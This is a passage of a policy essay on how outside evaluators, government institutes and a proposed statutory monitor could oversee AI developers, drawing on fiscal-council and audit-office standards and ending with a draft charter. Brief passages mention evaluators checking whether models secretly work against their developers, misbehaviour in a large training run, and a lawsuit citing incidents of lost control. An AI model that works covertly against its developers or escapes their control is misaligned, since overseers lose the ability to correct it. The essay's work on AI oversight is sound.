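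Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is doing a narrow review and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will get more information and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

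OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

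Assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

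Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers can at least tell an incomplete investigation from a reassuring one. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain limits on the findings an essential part of the agreement.

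Formal terms do not help if employees are afraid to talk, because an evaluator cannot easily detect what nobody mentions. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

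### Government institutes and international panels

Government institutes are publicly funded but do not necessarily have a right to see a developer's data. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. Both were set up by executive decision, without dedicated legislation, and test unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

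In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names and put more emphasis on national security. The change may have been sensible, but it also shows that a minister can redirect such a body without dismissing its head or asking the legislature. Congress, by contrast, was able to vote on closing the Office of Technology Assessment.

An institute can test a model without the developer's permission if anyone can download it. In autumn 2025 the US center published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The result suited the US government, so publishing it is weak evidence that the center would publish something equally damaging about an American company that had given it early access.

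Two international panels review evidence that others have produced. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of an agreement among governments at the 2023 AI summit in Britain, and the UK institute supports its secretariat. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Neither panel can demand a company's records. They can compare studies and publish unwelcome conclusions, but they cannot supply evidence that is missing from every study.

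### New legal powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can require documents from developers, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

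The Commission can use these powers to check whether a developer is complying with the Act or to investigate EU-wide risks from a model, but it has no general mandate to measure how easily a public agency could stop using that model. Confidentiality rules also protect trade secrets, so the Commission may learn much more than it can publish.

In the United States, the states have gone further than Congress. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess new models, and the state also adopted laws on auditors in 2026. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An annual requirement prevents a developer from skipping an audit in a bad year, but the auditor's independence depends largely on who chooses and pays them.

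Courts can sometimes obtain evidence too, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit starts after the harm and may take years.

| Measurer | Legal basis | Who grants access | Who pays | Who can remove the head | Can it publish without consent? |
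|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research index | None | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No, the company decides |
| METR | Private agreements | Developers | Donors, with free model use from developers | Its board | Its conclusions at Anthropic, subject to redactions |
| Epoch AI | None needed for public data | Mostly nobody | Grants and contracts | Its board | Yes, unless a contract prevents it |
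| UK AI Security Institute | Executive decision | Developers, by agreement | UK government | Its department | Depends on the agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Executive decision | Developers, by agreement, except for downloadable models | US government | Commerce Department | Yes for downloadable models, otherwise depends on the agreement |
| International AI Safety Report | Agreement among governments | Nobody, since it uses published research | UK government supports the secretariat | No statutory protection for the chair | Yes |
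| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Nobody, since it uses published research | The UN provides support | Members have three-year terms | Yes |
| European Commission | EU AI Act | The Commission can demand it | EU budget | The Commission appoints its own officials | Yes, except confidential information |

### Does voluntary access give better data?

The argument for voluntary access is that outsiders often do not know what to ask for. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited it back twice and, on the last visit, supplied a more complete set of transcripts because METR had pointed out gaps. An inspector with a legal order might have received only the documents it named, after the company's lawyers had read them. Staff may also explain a confusing record more openly to a guest than to someone who can impose a fine.

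Voluntary access can also be quick. METR's team arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, just over two weeks after the attack. Illinois's audits will not begin until 2028. Even a willing regulator would need time to hire people who understand the evidence.

Developers can reasonably worry about how outsiders will protect their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried and failed to reach internal data in May. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A developer that chooses its evaluators can check their security first, but a law could also set security standards for evaluators.

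One argument against voluntary access is that a developer with something serious to hide is less likely to invite an evaluator, so the available reports may describe the more careful companies. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so each one that stays out leaves a large gap. The reports are also hard to compare. METR studied the speed of research at Anthropic but will examine a single training run at OpenAI, and nobody can use those two reports to rank the companies.

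Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Bank inspectors have the same daily contact with staff that makes voluntary access useful. But they work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them when it dislikes a finding. The comparison therefore supports compulsory access more than it supports a voluntary pledge.

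Compulsion would not solve every problem, and an audit law passed too early could lead companies to document the wrong things. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing may be premature, because companies do not make standard safety claims for auditors to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation but was writing in a personal capacity, wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop those methods.

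METR's record at Anthropic offers some support for the voluntary approach. METR criticised the company's risk report in May and received wider access later in the year. However, those criticisms did not oblige Anthropic to change anything. If a monitor's estimate could stop a training run or lose a developer a government contract, the developer would have a much stronger reason not to invite the monitor back.

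## What mandate, funding and tenure would an AI monitor need?

To operate without an invitation, a monitor would need a law setting out what it may demand, who pays for it and who can remove its head. The closest published standards cover fiscal councils and national audit offices. Their drafters had government budgets in mind, so applying them to AI requires inference.

### The existing standards

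The OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions*, adopted in 2014, contains 22 non-binding recommendations. Several protect a council from its government. The law should specify the length of the head's term and the process for dismissal for cause, and the term should preferably not follow the electoral cycle. The council should have timely access to all relevant information, choose its own work within its mandate and publish in its own name on dates set in advance. Other recommendations guard the public against poor work by the council itself. Its head should have proven competence, it should publish its data and methods, and outside experts should evaluate its work.

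In *Minimum Standards and Strengthening the Mandates of national IFIs* (2022), the EU Network of Independent Fiscal Institutions called for minimum standards at EU level, particularly to help fiscal councils with limited resources and mandates. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues list these standards as a mandate to publish and to address government and parliament, sufficient resources, timely information, a comply-or-explain rule, and safeguards against political pressure. Directive 2024/1265 has since put much of this into EU law.

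Caldera Sánchez and colleagues also updated an index of councils' independence that follows the OECD Principles. It gives equal weight to four areas: leadership, law and finance, daily operations, and information and transparency. The few large institutions that produce official forecasts, such as Britain's OBR, scored highest on average. Some small councils also did well in particular areas, so a small monitor need not be weak. Funding was a common weakness. Only 14 percent of councils had multi-year funding guaranteed by law, and 54 percent had a separate line in the budget.

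Averaging a council's scores can hide a weakness that a hostile government would exploit. Suppose councils are scored from 0 to 1 in four categories: leadership, operations, information, and law and finance. Council A scores 0.9 in the first three but 0.1 in the fourth, while Council B scores 0.65 in all four. Council A has the higher average, 0.70, even though a ministry could shut it down by withholding its funding. The designers of an AI monitor should therefore pay more attention to its lowest score than to its average.

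Practice can also fall well short of the law. The OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), written with an organisation that supports national audit offices, cites a survey of 166 such offices. Fewer than half had full access to the information they needed in 2023, down from 70 percent in 2017. In a smaller survey, 50 offices named the factors that strengthened their independence, and 58 percent of those factors were informal ones that a charter can't supply, such as trust and professional norms.

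### Northern Ireland's fiscal council bill

In *Northern Ireland Fiscal Council Bill*, a submission to the Northern Ireland Assembly's finance committee, OECD staff assessed the bill against the Principles and found it well aligned with 10, partly aligned with four and poorly aligned with seven. The remaining principle requires broad political support, which nobody can judge from the text of a bill.

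| Subject | What the bill provides | What OECD staff suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Clear functions and freedom to start its own work | Require a report on every fiscal event, not just one a year |
| Information | A legal right to government information | Add a way to escalate disputes |
| Appointment | The Department of Finance appoints the members | State the qualifications, stagger the terms and consider approval by a second authority |
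| Staff | The council hires, but the department approves the terms | Give the council full control |
| Money | The council's costs sit within the department's budget | Create a separate budget line |
| Requests from the Assembly | Nothing | Set out a formal procedure |
| Outside review | Periodic independent reviews | Say who pays for them |

The bill sets out the council's duties well but does little to protect its independence. The department that prepares the budget the council assesses would also choose the council's members, approve the terms of employment and hold the money. An AI monitor would have the same problem if its money came from the ministry that buys the government's AI systems.

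### Measuring, grading or recommending

A monitor that only measures will provoke the least opposition, but it leaves readers to decide whether 19 months is too long to spend taking a service back from AI. If it also recommends policies, it joins the debate. The OECD would keep fiscal councils out of policy-making to avoid even the appearance of partisanship, but Caldera Sánchez and colleagues found that nearly all small councils give policy advice, mostly about complying with fiscal rules.

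Grading against a limit set by parliament looks like the best compromise for an AI monitor. The monitor could report that the benefits agency needs 19 months when the limit is 12, without advising the agency to keep or drop the system. It could still recommend better records or a repeat measurement, which are within its expertise. However, a grade attracts more political pressure than a number alone.

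The monitor should also leave agencies to fix the problems it finds. OECD/IDI warn that an audit office that designs a ministry's internal controls may no longer be able to assess them independently, and that managers may come to see the controls as the auditor's job. A monitor that wrote the benefits agency's retraining plan would likewise be testing its own work when it ran the next drill.

European experience suggests that young councils should begin with a narrow mandate and expand it once they have built a reputation. But the law should not limit an AI monitor to a fixed list of reports. According to the European Commission, France's council can publish opinions only on certain budget laws, which leaves it little room to warn about problems elsewhere.

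### A right to data

Spain's fiscal council had a legal right to information, but public bodies refused some of its requests and answered others so late that it missed the legal deadlines for its own reports. In 2016 the council took the central government to court. The government then stopped requiring every request to go through an intermediary and removed an exception for "auxiliary" information. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues think the rules are still too vague about procedures and timing. South Korea's parliamentary budget office sets a deadline for each request through an electronic system, but the answers can still be late or incomplete.

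A monitor's right to data needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. An AI monitor could list overdue requests in every report and ask a court to enforce them. Written agreements with ministries could settle routine questions of format and timing, as they do for the fiscal councils in Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

Access to company records is harder to secure, because the OECD Principles deal with information held by governments. A law could give the monitor direct access to a supplier's records, although in the United States the head of a monitor with that power might lose any protection from removal. Public agencies could instead require access in their contracts and refuse to buy from suppliers that reject it. This would not reach companies that sell nothing to the government, but it would cover the systems a public-service monitor most needs to examine, provided agencies could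 find another supplier when one refused.

Confidentiality is a reasonable concern, but it need not prevent measurement. The OECD suggests safeguards such as security clearance for staff who handle sensitive information. The monitor would usually need to publish how many months it would take to leave a system and how much that would cost, not the system's design.

### Staff and money

Existing monitors differ greatly in size. The table draws on Swagel's budget request for the CBO and the budget documents of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and GAO.

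| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Budget per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARF, Colombia | About $0.6 million (2026) | 8 | $75,000 |
| CBO | $76.3 million (requested for 2027) | 285 | $268,000 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | $704 million (2025) | 2,019 | $349,000 |
| GAO | $910 million (requested for 2027) | 3,210 | $283,000 |

Like the BLS, an AI monitor would have to collect its own data, but from far fewer organisations. If it ran 40 drills a year and each took four people six weeks, it would need five teams, or 20 people. Another 15 analysts and 10 people for legal work, security and publication would bring the staff to 45. At the CBO's cost per employee, the monitor would need about $12 million a year, which is 20 times CARF's budget but less than a sixth of the CBO's.

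Funding the monitor through an annual vote gives legislators the most control over its budget and the easiest way to punish it. In April 2026 a House subcommittee approved a bill that would cut GAO's funding by $200 million, about a quarter. POGO's *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability*, a letter from an advocacy group opposed to the cut, says GAO would lose 1,000 employees. The same bill would limit GAO's ability to sue for records that agencies withhold.

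A multi-year funding settlement slows retaliation. It should rise with prices and allow for new duties; Ireland's cap rises with inflation but makes no allowance for new duties. A monitor needs the right to hire as well as the money to pay people. Between 2025 and 2026 the BLS's budget rose slightly, to $708.5 million, while its staff fell by 12 percent to 1,773. Spain's council gets most of its income from fees paid by public bodies, yet the finance ministry must approve any new posts.

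An endowment would end the yearly argument over funding but would be expensive to set up. If the fund could pay out 3 percent a year after inflation, a $12 million annual budget would require $400 million at the start, more than five times the CBO's annual budget. Legislators would also find it harder to correct a wasteful monitor, though a later legislature could still pass a law to take the money back.

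A levy on AI developers is appealing because their products create the need for the monitor, but the monitor's income would then rise and fall with the industry it measures. If three companies paid equal shares, losing one would cut the budget by a third. The government could avoid this by collecting the levy as a tax and paying the monitor a fixed amount. The levy would then save taxpayers money but add nothing to the monitor's independence, which would still depend on the multi-year settlement.

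### Appointment and tenure

Portugal and Greece, like Ireland and Italy, limit the finance ministry's say over who leads the fiscal council. The president of the court of auditors and the central bank governor take part in nominations there, according to the European Commission. In Paraguay, the Senate publicly proposes a shortlist for the head of the national audit office, and the lower house elects one candidate in a recorded vote. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues suggest requiring a qualified majority in parliament, such as two-thirds, so that the governing party usually needs opposition support.

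A high threshold also makes deadlock more likely, and a government may be content to leave the post vacant. The law therefore has to specify what happens if nobody agrees on a successor. If the previous head stays on, that person's supporters gain from delay. If a deputy takes over, as at GAO, the work continues under someone with less authority.

Alternatively, an independent panel could publish a ranked shortlist, and the top candidate would take office if parliament did not choose within 120 days. A party that blocked every candidate would then hand the decision to the panel. None of the existing standards proposes this, and some constitutions may forbid it. It would also give parties more reason to fight over who sits on the panel.

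To remove the lure of reappointment, OECD/IDI favour a long, fixed term without renewal. New Zealand's auditor-general serves a single term of seven years.

Boards can also replace their members one at a time, so that no government chooses everyone at once. With evenly spaced appointments, the share of seats a government fills is its time in office divided by the length of a term. Chile's fiscal council has five members with five-year terms, and one term ends each year. A president who serves four years therefore nominates four of the five members, although the Senate must approve them. With ten-year terms, the same president would nominate two. Staggered appointments keep a government from choosing a majority only if each term is more than twice as long as the government lasts. The drawback of ten-year terms is that a bad member may stay for a decade.

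A board can also slow the work, as in Chile, where all the members must approve everything the technical staff produce. An AI monitor's board could approve methods in advance and leave individual figures to the staff.

### Publication and location

The OECD recommends formal release dates for major reports and warns councils to avoid timing that appears to favour the government or the opposition. An AI monitor could adopt the US statistical agencies' yearly release calendar and let career staff publish if the post of head is vacant. Audit offices show why the right to publish needs to be written into law. On average they published 69 percent of their reports in 2023, down from 77 percent in 2020, and 14 percent of offices had no freedom to publish.

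The monitor's place in government affects all these protections. If it were in the executive branch, it would be close to the agencies whose files it needs, but a president could try to change who supervises it. The Census Project's *White House Releases Initial Details of Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Proposal* (2026) reports that the Trump administration supports moving the BLS into the Commerce Department, alongside two other statistical agencies. The merger may be sensible, but it would also change who supervises the jobs figures.

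A monitor attached to the legislature would be further from the ministries it measures and closer to the people who set its limits, but the majority could still abolish it. It could also be housed with the national audit office. The European Commission found that fiscal councils inside larger institutions can benefit from the host's credibility and gain some protection for their budgets, but may be harder for the public to recognise.

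An international body is harder for one government to punish, but it usually has little power to help. *EU fiscal governance*, a summary of a report by the European Court of Auditors, warns of the "limited effectiveness" of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission. Between 2018 and 2025, the organisation that co-wrote the 2026 guidance on audit offices took up 18 cases of threats to the offices' independence. It issued four reports and seven statements of concern, which may embarrass a government but can't replace lost funding.

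If there were several official monitors, capturing one would matter less, but a government could quote whichever gave the more favourable figure. The EU's auditors saw a risk that the Commission and national fiscal councils would reach inconsistent conclusions about the same fiscal rules. For AI, a single official monitor attached to the legislature seems preferable. It would publish enough data for universities to repeat its calculations, and a foreign panel would review its methods.

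### A draft charter

The charter below combines these choices for an imaginary country. The last column separates what the standards recommend from what is inference.

| Subject | Clause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Measure how long public services would need to work without AI, and at what cost. Grade the results against limits set by parliament. | Adapted from the OECD Principles; the subject and the grading are inference |
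| Data | Public bodies and their AI suppliers must answer within 30 days. A court can enforce requests, and the monitor lists overdue ones. | OECD for government data; the rest is inference |
| Money and staff | A five-year budget that rises with prices, freedom to hire, and a reserve worth three months' spending. | OECD for multi-year funding and hiring; the reserve is inference |
| Appointment | A panel ranks candidates in public. Parliament chooses by two-thirds, or the top candidate takes office after 120 days. | OECD/IDI for a qualified majority; the default is inference |
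| Tenure | The head serves one seven-year term. A board of five, with staggered ten-year terms, must approve changes of method. | New Zealand's term for the head; the board is inference |
| Removal | Only for serious misconduct or incapacity, by a two-thirds vote, with 60 days' notice and published reasons. | OECD for dismissal for cause; the vote and notice are inference |
| Publication | Dates fixed a year ahead, with release by career staff. | OECD for fixed dates; release by staff is inference |
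| Review | An outside evaluation every five years, paid for from the protected budget. | OECD for evaluation; the interval follows Irish and Lithuanian practice |

### Four attacks on the charter

Suppose a prime minister or president dismisses the monitor's head on the evening an unfavorable report comes out. Under the removal clause, the dismissal has no effect without a vote in parliament, and the notice period gives outsiders 60 days to examine the accusation. The clause offers no protection if the government controls two-thirds of the seats. In the United States, a court might also strike it down if the monitor were part of the executive branch. Even if the head were removed, career staff would still publish the next figure on time.

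No clause can stop a head who survives such an attempt from softening the next report. OECD/IDI observe that governments often try to discredit an audit office before weakening it, and that a good reputation makes doing so politically riskier. The monitor would therefore have to earn a good reputation before a government tried to discredit it.

Next, the finance ministry withholds two months' money, the same shortfall that threatened CARF. The five-year budget sets how much the monitor should receive but doesn't ensure that the ministry pays it. With a budget of $1 million a month, the monitor could draw $2 million from its $3 million reserve and keep operating. Without the reserve, it would probably have to cancel drills first, losing about seven of the year's 40 over the two months. The reserve could not cover a second such shortfall unless someone refilled it. The monitor could sue for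 the missing payments, but a court might take longer than the one month that the remaining $1 million would cover.

A government might instead wait for the head's term to end, block every candidate and then install a loyalist. The 120-day limit shortens the vacancy, and the staff keep publishing during it. But if the government has influenced the panel, the loyalist may top the panel's list, and the tenure and removal clauses would then protect that person for seven years.

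The board offers some defence against a loyalist head. A government that lasted four years would have chosen only two of the board's five members, so the head would struggle to get a misleading method approved. The head could still send the drill teams to agencies that were likely to do well, so the charter should also require the monitor to choose most of the agencies at random. Nothing in the charter would catch a competent loyalist who obeyed every rule but never looked for problems, though an outside evaluation might do so up to five years later.

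Finally, the benefits agency refuses to provide contact details for its 370 former caseworkers. The monitor lists the refusal and goes to court, but it must publish before the court rules. In the earlier drill, the agency's current staff counted as 20 of the 400 full-strength caseworkers it needs. If 200 former staff returned, as the agency claims, it would have to train 180 people in eight classes and would need 14 months. If none returned, it would need 16 classes and 22 months. Both estimates exceed the 12-month limit, so the monitor can publish a range of 14 to 22 months and report the breach without the contact details.

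A complete refusal is more damaging. If the agency also blocked the drill, the range would run from the 11 months it claims to 22, and nobody could tell whether it had exceeded the limit. Parliament could decide in advance to treat an unverified service as a breach, which would give the agency a reason to cooperate. That would not help if the agency had never kept the records, or if a foreign supplier held them outside the court's jurisdiction.

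### The democratic objection

The monitor would be unelected, yet it could demand private records, embarrass ministers and trigger a costly response. Agencies would also start organising their work around whatever it measured. It might exaggerate, because alarming figures would help it argue for a larger budget. If it became biased or complacent, voters could not remove it.

Under the draft charter, Parliament sets the limits, chooses the response and can change either by an ordinary vote. The monitor makes no policy decisions, but politicians cannot alter its figures or quietly punish the person who published them. Companies could challenge excessive requests in court, and the law could require the monitor to use their records only for measurement and to print an agency's reply beside each estimate.

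Some choices in the measurement are political, however. The 19-month estimate assumes that the benefits agency must return to its full former output. If claimants could accept 80 percent of that output in an emergency, the agency would need the equivalent of 320 caseworkers instead of 400. It would have to train 245 people instead of 325, and the estimate would fall to 16 months. Statisticians have no special authority to decide how long disabled people should wait for money. Parliament should set the required level of output before the monitor makes its first estimate.

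Outside evaluation is the main protection against a monitor that does its job badly. The OECD suggests several forms, such as a permanent advisory panel or a review by another country's fiscal council. The monitor should not choose its own evaluators, since it could pick sympathetic ones, and neither should a ministry with a grievance against it. A parliamentary committee could select them from candidates proposed by similar bodies abroad.

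A review date would let parliament act on the findings. If the monitor closed automatically unless parliament renewed it, opponents could end it by doing nothing, and the monitor would have a reason to soften its criticism as the date approached. It would be safer to require a vote after each evaluation and let the monitor continue unless a majority voted to close it. A useless monitor might then survive because nobody cared enough to end it. But if evaluators found that agencies learned nothing new from its drills, a majority could still close it openly, as Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment.
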